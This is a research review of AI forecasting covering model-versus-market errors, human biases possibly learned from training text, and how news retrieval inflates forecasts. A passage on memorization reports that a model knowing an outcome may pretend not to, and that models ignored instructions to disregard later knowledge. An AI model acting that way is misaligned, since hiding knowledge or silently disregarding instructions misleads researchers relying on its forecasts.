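Lee and colleagues found that, across questions, the size of a model's error had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the market's. They reasonably take this as a sign that models and markets partly struggle with different questions. But the market's errors shrink more than the models' as a question nears its close, so some of the low correlation reflects different accuracy rather than difficulty with different questions.

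Cases where a model and the market disagree provide a more direct test. When the market price was within ten points of 50%, Claude's forecast differed from it by more than 20 points in 68 cases and was more accurate in 81% of them. When the price was within ten points of 0% or 100%, there were 81 such disagreements, and Claude was more accurate in only 20% of them. Several of these forecasts concern the same market at different times, so the number of independent cases is smaller. Even so, a model that can't see the price doesn't simply reproduce the crowd's view, and its disagreements seem most useful when the crowd is unsure.

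Competing bots seem to share much of their error. Metaculus calculated how teams of different sizes would have done against the Pros in the spring 2026 tournament. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots all scored about −2. Scores fell for larger teams until leveling off at around 50 bots. Most of the benefit came from adding the second bot, as one would expect if the bots shared much of their error. However, each added bot was also weaker than the last, and the differences among the small teams were no larger than the noise.

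*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the outcome problem by measuring the distance between forecasts directly. The researchers gave each model search results and 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's spring 2025 bot tournament. GPT-5's and Kimi K2.5's forecasts were close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Grok 4's forecasts were further away, as were those of a model the researchers had trained specifically for forecasting.

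Distance alone can't show which model is wrong, so Aitchison and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among the models. They then removed each model in turn and found the best combination without it. On their scale, answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered the best score by 1.7 points, although Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, so either could largely replace the other. These drops are small and reported without confidence intervals, and the researchers consider the ranking more reliable than the exact sizes. They work at Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems.

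The developer of the highest-placed bot with public code in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament included Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with other models'. But in Lee and colleagues' study, a later version, Grok 4.1-fast, had the errors most like the market's.

Some of the similarity that Aitchison and colleagues found may come from the models reading the same evidence. The researchers gathered the evidence in advance and put it into fixed prompts, rather than letting each model do its own searches. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that agents with identical evidence make nearly identical forecasts. If so, the models might have differed more if they had searched for themselves. An experiment would need to vary the models and the evidence independently to separate their effects. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends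 that tests of several agents report both how varied the models are and how much their evidence overlaps.

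## Do AI models learn their forecasting errors from human writing?

Models from different companies share some of their errors, and they all learned from human writing, so people may have made those errors first. Spiro concludes that people did, because the models lean too far towards Yes on much the same topics as Metaculus forecasters did before ChatGPT existed. That comparison covers only five topics and is too weak to support the conclusion. Economists have better evidence that models repeat some human mistakes, such as expecting recent trends to continue, but this evidence doesn't yet show that the models learned them from text.

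### From text to forecast

A language model first learns to predict text. It gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts it to put more probability on the one the author wrote. Suppose writers on some subject say that an event "will" happen in a share w of cases and "won't" in the rest. If the model gives "will" a probability of q, its average penalty is

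−[w ln q + (1 − w) ln(1 − q)],

which is smallest when q = w. The formula depends on what people wrote but not on what happened. Tetlock's experts gave 90% to events that happened about 70% of the time, and a model trained only to continue their sentences would learn to say 90% too.

*The Ghost in the Machine* (Bybee, 2023) makes the argument for economics. A sentence attributing rising prices to a shortage contains a theory of how prices work. A model trained on many such sentences can apply that theory to a new headline about oil producers cutting output and predict higher inflation. About 60% of the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, came from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and the theories in those pages may be wrong.

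The human writing that models learn from also contains corrections, such as final results, official statistics and research on how forecasters go wrong. A model can learn both that investors expect rising shares to keep rising and that researchers have found otherwise. A model trained on human text can therefore pick up a human error, but it won't necessarily do so.

Later tuning on people's ratings adds other habits, possibly including hedging towards 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions and found that the models generally didn't share people's response biases. Tuning on people's ratings made models less sensitive to changes in wording that sway people, but more sensitive to other changes.

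When someone asks about the future, the model combines what it has learned with what is in the prompt. Chaudhry (2025), in *Bybee 2025 Discussion*, describes this with a standard formula,

forecast = θs + (1 − θ)m,

where m is the model's starting view, s is what the new information suggests, and θ is the weight the model gives that information. If a model starts from 2% inflation, reads news that suggests 5% and gives the news a weight of 0.4, it forecasts 3.2%. Training text could bias the starting view, or teach the model to react too strongly or too weakly to news. A slanted article biases s instead, and that error comes from what the model has just read.

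### Five topics

Spiro sorted questions by topic and calculated how far forecasts leaned towards Yes in each topic. The lean is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, in percentage points. The dividing line is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Topic | Questions before / after | Models | Community before | Community after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
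| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 |

Across the five topics, the correlation between the models' leans and the community's was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 after it. Spiro takes the first figure as a sign that the models learned human biases, but acknowledges that the analysis is only suggestive.

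The correlation is 0.87, but with only five topics its p-value is 0.053. Without the technology topic, it falls to 0.55, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that far from zero about 45% of the time.

The models' and the community's leans are also calculated from many of the same outcomes, the problem that affects Spiro's correlations between models. The community's 25-point lean on 16 technology questions means it expected four more events than happened. If each event had a 30% chance, luck would typically move the share that happened by about 11 points, which would shift both leans in the same direction. If the events were as predictable as the community's overall Brier score suggests, luck would still move that share by about 7 points. The models' leans have a standard deviation of only about 7 points across the five topics, so luck could explain much of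 the pattern they share with people.

The drop to −0.28 may be unrelated to ChatGPT. Spiro gives only one set of leans for the models, which seems to cover both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier one. People and models are therefore compared on mostly the same questions in the earlier period but mostly different ones in the later period, which would tend to lower the correlation even if nobody's habits had changed. Spiro's test gave a p-value of 0.92 for the change, probably because it was a one-sided test for an increase. A standard two-sided approximation gives about 0.10, which isn't significant either.

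Spiro also suggests that Metaculus users may have noticed AI's overconfidence about technology and corrected for it, since their lean on that topic fell from 25 points to −8. But a lean of −8 points on eight questions amounts to less than one event.

A model could also match the crowd by remembering the crowd's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that human forecasts may be in a model's training data. Many of the older Metaculus forecasts were public for years before developers trained the models in Spiro's study, so some of the resemblance may come from memorized forecasts rather than learned biases.

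### Did people copy the models?

People and models could also share errors because people took them from AI. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, comparing the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after February 1, 2023. On average, the community had moved towards the models' forecasts (r = 0.20, p = 0.007). But people who follow the news tend to move towards the truth, and so would a model that had seen the answers. Spiro therefore separated the two effects:

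change in forecast = a + b₁(outcome − old forecast) + b₂(model's forecast − old forecast).

The estimate of b₁ was 0.061, so the community closed about 6% of its distance from the outcome. The estimate of b₂ was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. At that estimate, a model forecast 20 points above the community's would raise the community's forecast by about half a point, but the interval includes zero, so this is not a detectable influence.

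The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but the study's standard error implies that roughly 1,300 would be needed to reach the usual 80% chance. The study also used the wrong models for this purpose, since nobody could consult GPT-4o in February 2023 and the original ChatGPT may have given quite different forecasts.

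### Expectations from newspaper headlines

Economists can compare models with people in more detail, because surveys of investors and professional forecasters go back decades. Bybee took 300 Wall Street Journal articles from each month between 1984 and 2021 and gave GPT-3.5 the headlines one at a time. For each headline, GPT-3.5 predicted whether the news would increase or decrease each of 14 quantities, such as inflation or the S&P 500 stock index, or answered that it was uncertain. Bybee scored each quantity by subtracting the number of decreases from the number of increases and dividing by their total. For the S&P 500, GPT-3.5 predicted an increase for 15% of headlines and a decrease for 27%, a score of −0.28 for the whole period.

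The S&P 500 scores correlated with the expectations reported in a monthly survey of individual investors (0.35) and a quarterly survey of chief financial officers (0.59). Surveys of people match one another about as closely, with an average correlation of 0.43 in an earlier study.

The model also made some of the same mistakes as investors. Both became more optimistic after the market rose, but the market then tended to do worse. In an interview with Chicago Booth, his business school, Bybee traces the model's error to its explanations, which didn't seem to account for the fact that good news about a company should raise its share price today rather than later.

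Much of this may come from the headlines. If newspapers print more cheerful stories after the market rises, a program that just counted cheerful words would also produce forecasts like an optimistic investor's. Bybee acknowledged in an earlier draft, *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023), that the errors could come from either the model or the articles. The prompt was also about each story's effect on the market, rather than where the market would end up.

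Bybee's comparison with the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly survey run by the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, is weaker evidence of a shared error. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with changes in the professionals' forecasts, but only 0.07 with the forecasts themselves. When the scores were high, the quantities being forecast also tended to turn out higher than the professionals had expected (r = 0.14). Bybee interprets this as matching professional forecasters' well-known tendency to react too slowly to news. But this last correlation uses the professionals' errors, not the model's. A model that used the news better than the professionals, or one that remembered the outcomes, would produce the same correlation.

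GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it may have seen nearly all of the outcomes. Bybee argues that hindsight would bring the model closer to the truth and make human-like errors harder to find, which is reasonable for the stock market results. The model's forecasts also resembled the surveys when it used later articles, for which the earlier draft reports a correlation of 0.46 with the investor survey over 79 weeks and 0.61 with changes in the professionals' forecasts over five quarters. Memory of the outcomes therefore doesn't seem to explain the resemblance, but a year and a half is too short to show that the model kept making the same errors.

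### Following the trend

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) used more than 1,200 weekly contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the following week. The researchers gave GPT-4o the previous 12 weeks of returns for the same stocks, without names or dates, and asked it to rank them too. Newspaper headlines can't have biased the model's forecasts, because it was given only numbers.

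People and the model both ranked stocks higher if they had recently done well, and gave the most weight to the latest week. This was a mistake, because those stocks tended to do worse the following week. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.28, so people and the model shared this habit but often disagreed about individual stocks. Anthropic's Claude also followed trends when Chen and colleagues asked it about the whole market, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.78 with GPT-4o's.

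The outcomes predated GPT-4o's training, but the model probably wasn't recalling them, since a model that recognized the stocks should have ranked them better. It made the common mistake even though its training text probably covered short-term reversals, which economists have known about for decades. One 1990 paper on them has nearly 4,000 citations.

GPT-4o didn't copy every human bias. In a separate test on 10,000 randomly chosen pairs of stock and month, Chen and colleagues asked it for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the next month's return. The range contained the actual return 76.9% of the time, so GPT-4o was far better calibrated than the chief financial officers in an earlier survey. But its central forecasts were too optimistic, averaging 2.2% a month compared with an actual average of 1.15%. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to its tendency to avoid forecasting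 losses.

Computer-generated numbers rule out memory altogether. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) repeated an experiment on people by Afrouzi and colleagues, using the model Qwen3-32B. It had to forecast series of the form

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + noise.

When ρ is 0, the latest value contains no information about the next one. When ρ is 1, the series is a random walk, and with no drift the best forecast is the latest value. Qwen overreacted in both cases. When it raised a forecast by one unit, the outcome was on average 0.46 units below the new forecast if ρ was 0, and 0.26 units below it if ρ was 1. People also overreact most when the latest value is least useful for predicting the next one.

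This is good evidence that a model can make a human-like error without having seen the answer, but it is less clear that the error comes from human writing. The model had to give its forecasts as changes from the latest value, a format chosen to imitate the way people anchor on that value, and this may have encouraged overreaction. A model might also learn to continue trends from any text that contains regular patterns, including tables and computer code. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) ran the same kind of experiment on several models and found human-like forecasts among the smaller ones.

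### When the model has seen the answers

Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) come closer to giving people and models the same task in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. They told models to play the survey's real participants, gave them economic data from the time, and had them forecast 23 variables for each quarter from 1999 to 2023. The simulated survey resembled the real one in accuracy, median forecasts, revisions to those forecasts and disagreement among participants. In a 2025 summary of the work, Hansen and colleagues add that the models were often more accurate than people, particularly at longer horizons.

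But the prompts included past medians from the survey, so the models may have stayed close to those medians. Hansen and colleagues attribute the models' extra accuracy to information hidden in past human forecasts. Memory could also explain that accuracy, since recently trained models will have seen the outcomes for most of the period.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't stop it from using that knowledge. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in particular quarters, and told it to use no information from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that cutoff and 98.0% for later quarters within its training data, but only 40% for quarters after its training data ended. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that memory can also distort studies of bias, because a model that knows the outcome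 may pretend not to. If a model makes a human-like error in such a study, it may be imitating a human forecaster rather than making a mistake of its own.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, tested whether models follow such instructions. They gave each model the same economic figures twice, with the same instruction to use no knowledge from after a certain date, and changed only the date on which it was supposed to be making the forecast. A model that followed the instruction should have given the same forecast both times, but none of the models passed. In one prompt, dated May 2005, they barred any knowledge from after May 2002 except the figures provided, and asked Kimi K2 to forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year later. The model reasoned at length from the experience of the 1990s and answered 5%, which was exactly right. That one forecast could have been luck,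 but the changes in forecasts across the tests suggest that the models weren't following the instruction.

Some researchers doubt that models closely resemble people. Rillo, an economist at Yale, found that human and model-generated expectations differed by an order of magnitude, and concluded that using models in place of survey respondents has fundamental limits.

### Other ways to make a human-like error

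A general tendency to answer Yes, rather than a learned view of the future, could explain why Spiro's models leaned towards Yes. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question says, but models don't reliably do so. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 37,975 variations of questions in English, German and Polish, and in English the models leaned towards No. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found a strong bias towards Yes in some models and towards No in others. Neither paper tested forecasts, so a tendency to answer Yes remains a possible explanation for Spiro's result.

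Spiro asked each question in only one direction. Researchers could test for a tendency to say Yes by also asking the reverse of each question. If a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing, the answers add up to 120% instead of 100%, and ten points of each come from that tendency.

The content of the question may also make a model more likely to answer Yes, since the background text often explains why the event might happen. Chaudhry suggests giving a model headlines unrelated to the economy, such as celebrity gossip, and asking whether the stock market will go up or down. The answers would show which direction the model tends to predict without relevant news.

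A lack of information can produce a pattern across topics much like the one Spiro found. Suppose a model and a crowd know nothing about two topics and give every event a 30% chance. If 10% of events happen on the first topic and 40% on the second, both will be 20 points too high on the first and 10 points too low on the second. Their errors match perfectly even though neither has a human bias about either topic.

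A model with outdated knowledge can also make the same error as human forecasters without learning it from them. Many economists failed to foresee the rise in inflation in 2021, the subject of *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026). A model whose training text ended in 2019 would probably have missed it too, because inflation had been low for years.

### Changing the training text

Changing the training text is the most direct way to test whether an error comes from it. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without stock market commentary, and give both the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Luck in the outcomes would affect both models' errors equally, so it wouldn't distort the comparison. If removing the commentary lowered forecasts by five points on average, and the effect had a standard deviation of 20 points across questions,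 100 independent questions would give a standard error of two points, which is small enough to detect the change. The outcomes and human forecasts from the same date would then help show whether the model had learned a human error from the commentary.

*Who Saw It Coming?* uses a method that takes fewer resources, comparing one model's answers in different roles. This works only if hindsight affects every role equally and so cancels out. That may not be true if some roles lead the model to draw more on outcomes in its training data. The comparison also can't show whether an error common to all the roles came from human writing.

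Models trained only on text from before a known date avoid hindsight without needing instructions to ignore later events. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced a series of them called ChronoGPT-Instruct. The 1999 version learned only from text up to that year, so it can be tested on more than two decades of later events. Researchers could give each year's version the questions that professional forecasters answered at the time and compare the model's errors with theirs. These models are small, so they might do badly for reasons unrelated to human bias. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes newer, better models with up to 4 billion parameters (adjustable values), whose common-sense reasoning approaches that of an ordinary model of similar size.

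*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) ran the same economic tests on models whose training text ends at different dates. In a test on economic growth, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models did not score reliably better on periods covered by their training text than on later ones. The differences ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and every 95% interval included zero. This is encouraging for using such models without hindsight, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a fair amount of memorization. No published study seems to have compared the forecasting errors of these kinds of models with those of people forecasting at the same time.

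Models trained on much older text would provide a sharper contrast. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has an earlier cutoff and is noticeably worse at predicting writing from after that cutoff than writing from before it. But it is difficult to keep modern knowledge out of such models. *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* (Futurism, 2026) reports that talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933.

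According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), talkie, a language model with no knowledge of events after 1930, predicts that a second world war is unlikely. Many people in 1930 also thought one unlikely, and they may have had good reasons. To tell whether the model learned a mistake from them, researchers would need its answers to many questions about the 1930s and a record of what people expected and on what evidence.

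## What does reading the news do to an AI forecast?

A model's training text doesn't cover last week's events, so most forecasting systems search the news before they answer. In most tests this makes their forecasts more accurate, sometimes by a lot. But articles about a possible event tend to focus on why it might happen, and some models give higher probabilities the more they read. Several articles can also repeat one report, and a model that counts each as new evidence will be far too confident.

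### From question to forecast

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) use a typical five-step system. Each step can narrow or bias the evidence, as illustrated by the earlier question of whether OpenAI would file an S-1 by mid-March.

The model begins by breaking the question into smaller ones and writing five search queries. For the S-1 question, the obvious queries are about OpenAI's plans to go public. These will return articles that discuss a filing as a possibility. The model won't find out how often companies file later than reporters expect unless it searches for that too.

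The system then ranks articles from the previous 60 days by how closely their headline and first 1,500 characters match a query, and keeps the top 20. Rewrites of one news-agency story will match about equally well, so they can take up several of the 20 places. The 60-day limit also leaves out older cases that could provide a base rate.

Next, the model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system keeps up to ten that score at least 4. An article about banks preparing OpenAI's share sale would probably pass. One about delays at other companies might not, though it could be more useful. Some filtering is still necessary. *Automated Oracle*, by accelxr, cites a 2024 finding by Wang and colleagues that unfiltered news made forecasts worse than no news.

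The model then summarizes each article in up to eight bullet points. The prompt calls for specific details and discourages vague statements, so a summary could lose the reporter's caution. For example, "OpenAI is considering a filing, according to people familiar with the matter" might become "OpenAI is preparing to file". If the summary also drops the credit to the Wall Street Journal, the model can no longer identify two articles as having the same origin.

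Finally, the model lists at least three reasons for No and three for Yes, weighs them and gives a probability. It does this five times, and the system takes the median. This reduces random variation but can't correct slanted evidence, because all five forecasts use the same summaries. Some randomness remains. When Lu and Zhang ran one forecaster twice on the same questions, its answers differed by 6 points on average.

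Searching more doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compares a system that first works out what numbers it needs with one that searches first and then builds its estimate. The first ran about 12 searches per question, and its initial estimates had a Brier score of 0.080 (lower is better). The second ran about 24, collected more redundant or irrelevant material and scored 0.088.

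It is also hard to tell which article moved a forecast, because the model's written reasoning is a poor guide. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one article at a time from a model's prompt, on 354 questions. The change in the forecast had a correlation of only 0.215 with the change in the written reasoning.

### The cost of counting repeats

Suppose an event has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A newspaper then reports that it will happen. Such a report is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43%.

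Now suppose five outlets carry the story, but all of them took it from that newspaper. The right answer is still 43%. A forecaster who treats the five articles as independent multiplies the odds by three five times,

(1/4) × 3⁵ = 60.75,

which is a probability of 98%. The table shows what different ways of counting would cost on average if the five articles contain only one independent report.

| Reports counted | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
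|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.297 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.245 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.314 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.441 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.553 |

Even counting the report twice is worse than never having read it.

Repeated reports can add some evidence, because a second outlet may have checked the story with its own source. Five reports should then count as somewhere between one and five independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated such in-between values and tested whether models could find them. Each puzzle had two sources that gave three reports each, and each report was right 65% of the time. Three matching reports from one source count as three independent reports if they err independently, and as one if they are copies. They count as 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, and as 1.27 at 0.6.

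The prompt contained all the necessary numbers and showed which reports shared a source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three identical reports as about 2.9 independent ones. Starting from even odds, that would produce a forecast of 86% when the correct one is 65%. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the starting probability.

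Shao and colleagues also told the models to count each source only once. This instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies. But when reports from the same source had independent errors, it made Opus and Sol less accurate because they ignored useful evidence.

A model reading the news isn't told which articles share an origin. Word-for-word copies may be easier to handle, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models discount exact repetitions. But outlets often rewrite agency stories, and *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Naphade that paraphrased repetition can influence models more than distinct documents do. In its own study of medical evidence, models gave too much weight to multiple publications about the same clinical trial, even when they could recognize the connection.

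*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also reports that a model is more likely to adopt an outside source's mistake if it already found the wrong answer plausible. If so, a news story that matches a misconception in the training text would be especially persuasive, and competing models trained on similar text would tend to accept the same false story.

### More articles, higher forecasts

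Lu and Zhang tested their system on 500 resolved ForecastBench questions, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. Only 15% of the events in the questions happened. To keep out later information, they dated each article by when a web crawler had collected it, since the date printed on a page can be wrong.

The ranking score in the table is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

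| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, with news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Qwen, with news and a cautious setup | 39% | 0.184 | 0.744 |
| Hermes, no news | 42% | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes, with news | 48% | 0.226 | 0.750 |
| Always 15% | 15% | 0.127 | 0.5 |

With news, both models became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, but their Brier scores got worse. Qwen's score of 0.250 is no better than the score from answering 50% every time. The scores got worse mostly because the average forecast rose. The squared gap between Qwen's average forecast and the share of events that happened grew from (0.33 − 0.15)² to (0.49 − 0.15)², which accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.09 increase in its Brier score.

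The improvement in ranking is less certain. Only about 75 of the events happened, so each ranking score has a standard error of about 0.035. The gains from news were 0.015 for Qwen and 0.031 for Hermes, both smaller than that error. Lu and Zhang describe a larger gain for Qwen, from 0.71 to 0.74, but they compare the plain setup without news to the cautious setup with it.

They also report that the average forecast rose from 20% on questions with no retrieved articles to 46% on those with three to five. This overstates the effect of reading, because questions that attract coverage differ from those that don't. A fairer comparison is Qwen's average forecast on the same 500 questions, which rose from 33% to 49%.

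With news, the two models' average forecasts were both more than 30 points too high and only one point apart, compared with nine points apart without news. We would expect this if the articles pushed both models towards Yes, though the models may still have disagreed on individual questions.

The cautious setup gave Qwen a prompt stating that most such questions resolve to No and that coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen. It also kept at most five articles and applied a stricter relevance filter. Together these changes removed much of the increase in the average forecast, but the Brier score was still worse than without news. Genuine coverage also made the models' forecasts less accurate on particular questions, such as those about a reported apology letter from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump and a media deal between ESPN and the NFL.

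The publisher's name made no difference to how far articles moved Qwen's forecasts. Lu and Zhang gave the model identical articles under the names of major news agencies, obscure websites and the outlets that appeared most often in the collection, and the forecast moved by about 21 points in each case. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, by contrast, reports that a claimed source does change how much weight models give to evidence. The results may differ because Lu and Zhang's prompt for summarizing the articles doesn't ask for the publisher, so the name may be gone by the time the model forecasts. A forecaster that ignores who published a story is easy to mislead with planted false articles.

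These are small models, and Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger ones may be more skeptical.

### How much search helps stronger systems

The AIA Forecaster has the largest reported gain from search. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran it on live prediction markets, with and without search, and blocked the most popular prediction-market websites. On the 64 markets that closed by August 26, its Brier score was 0.361 without search and 0.100 with it, compared with 0.111 for the market price. The markets were still open when it made its forecasts, so leaked outcomes can't explain the gain.

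The gain is so large partly because the version without search did worse than answering 50% every time. All 64 markets also closed within 11 days of the start of the test, so recent news probably mattered more than it would for most questions. On a full set of ForecastBench questions, the same team's best search method improved the score only from 0.123 to 0.114, and their weakest only to 0.122.

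Lee and colleagues found that search improved the overall scores of all ten models in their Kalshi study. For Claude Opus 4.5, search cut the gap to the market's Brier score from about 59% to 7%. But search made forecasts worse in six of the 50 combinations of model and market stage.

Search improved forecasts much more just before a market closed than just after it opened. On average, the drop in a model's Brier score equaled 6% of the market's score just after opening and 118% just before closing. The market's score falls over time, which exaggerates the contrast, but it would have to fall twentyfold to explain all of it. Some of the benefit of search therefore seems to come from finding outcomes that are nearly settled.

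Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, avoided this by using only articles published at least a month before each question resolved. Their questions asked for a name or place, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. Retrieving passages from these articles improved accuracy by 9% to 18% across models of different sizes, and the improvement leveled off after five passages.

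However, Chandak and colleagues wrote their questions from news articles, so every answer made the news. They also note that the press reports some events late, which can make the answers easier to find. A question about who will become prime minister doesn't test whether coverage makes a model too confident that something will happen at all.

### News or prices?

A search can also find a market price, which a model may copy. Alur and colleagues separated the two effects on 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets.

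| What the model had | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price only | 0.103 |
| Search only | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |

The market price scored 0.096, so a model that found the price and copied it exactly would have improved by 0.020, about two-thirds of the 0.031 that search achieved without the price. If a system can visit market websites, a gain of 0.020 might come entirely from copying the price. The version with market sites blocked improved by more than that, so it must have found other useful information, unless the blocks failed. They covered only the largest prediction-market sites, and news articles sometimes quote the odds.

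These questions were also about past events. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained later information. Removing every response their checker flagged changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, although the checker missed some leaks.

In tests from *Do Your Own Research* (2026), every model that could see the price, even Claude Opus 4.5, moved close to the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it. The paper's main tests therefore hide the price. Lee and colleagues also left the price out of their prompts but mention no block on websites that show it, so some of the improvement they attribute to search could come from seeing prices.

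### Recency, rumors and changed meanings

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) examined how news changes a model's reasoning. Karkar and Chopra gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten short news extracts published before the question was created. They identified three kinds of mistakes.

One error is giving too much weight to the latest news. Without news, a model gave a 34% chance that the S&P 500 stock index would be above 6,050 on June 13, because the index was near a level it had struggled to pass. After reading about record highs and analysts raising their targets, the model gave 54%, but the index was not above 6,050 that day.

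Models also mistook rumors for decisions. Without news, one model predicted with 85% confidence that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that suggested such tariffs were "likely", it predicted with 65% confidence that they would. The question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline, and they weren't.

In the third kind of mistake, the news leads the model to misinterpret the question. One question was whether applications for MATS, an academic program, would open in March. The model correctly leaned towards Yes until it read search results about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. It then answered No, because registration for the show opens months earlier. Any bot that relies on the most prominent search results could make this mistake, whichever company built its model.

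Karkar and Chopra chose cases in which the news turned a right answer into a wrong one, and they don't count how often each mistake occurs. Choosing cases by their outcome makes the stock market example weak, since 54% may have been a sensible forecast even though the index fell short. The other two examples contain mistakes that a careful reader could spot without knowing the outcome.

Their Brier scores also seem unreliable. Without news, GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities were on the right side of 50% that often, its score could be no worse than 0.34 (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1). The models gave a Yes or No and a separate confidence, so the calculation may have treated some confident No answers as confident Yes answers. The accuracy figures don't depend on the confidence numbers.

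### When news informs and when it inflates

News seems to help AI forecasts most when it reports facts that the outcome depends on, such as an injury before a match or the latest economic figures. It tends to inflate forecasts when most of the coverage is speculation about something that usually doesn't happen. Three studies that break down their results by subject broadly support this.

The third comes from *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine open models on 216 resolved Polymarket questions. The models could search only a fixed archive of Reddit posts, limited to those written before the forecast date. The *Hindcast* column in the table shows the number of wrong answers that search corrected minus the number of right answers it spoiled, summed across eight models. The first column shows the average across Karkar and Chopra's four models.

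| Subject | Karkar and Chopra: accuracy without and with news | Ye and colleagues: net answers corrected | Lee and colleagues: models that search helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 52% → 59% | +16 | 10 of 10 |
| Finance | 47% → 59% | +7 (trading) | 5 of 10 |
| Politics | 67% → 68% | −7 | 3 of 10 |
| Technology | 68% → 58% | −5 | 4 of 10 |
| Entertainment | 63% → 49% | −31 | – |

The individual figures are uncertain because Karkar and Chopra had only 25 questions per subject, and Lee and colleagues had 30 markets per subject and gave no confidence intervals. But in all three studies, search helped with sports and hurt with technology. Search also helped all ten of Lee and colleagues' models with economic questions. The largest drop in accuracy was in politics, where GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, but with search its Brier score was 48% higher (worse) than the market's.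 That may be because political reporting contains a lot of speculation, though Lee and colleagues suggest that the decisive information often isn't public.

The entertainment questions in *Hindcast* show most clearly how news can inflate a forecast. Nearly all of them asked whether a particular song would be number one on the Billboard chart in a given week, and nearly all resolved to No. Without search, the models usually stayed near the low base rate and were right. With search, they found fans predicting a hit and counted the enthusiasm as evidence. Every plausible contender has fans, so a model that reads about each song separately could expect several songs to be number one in the same week.

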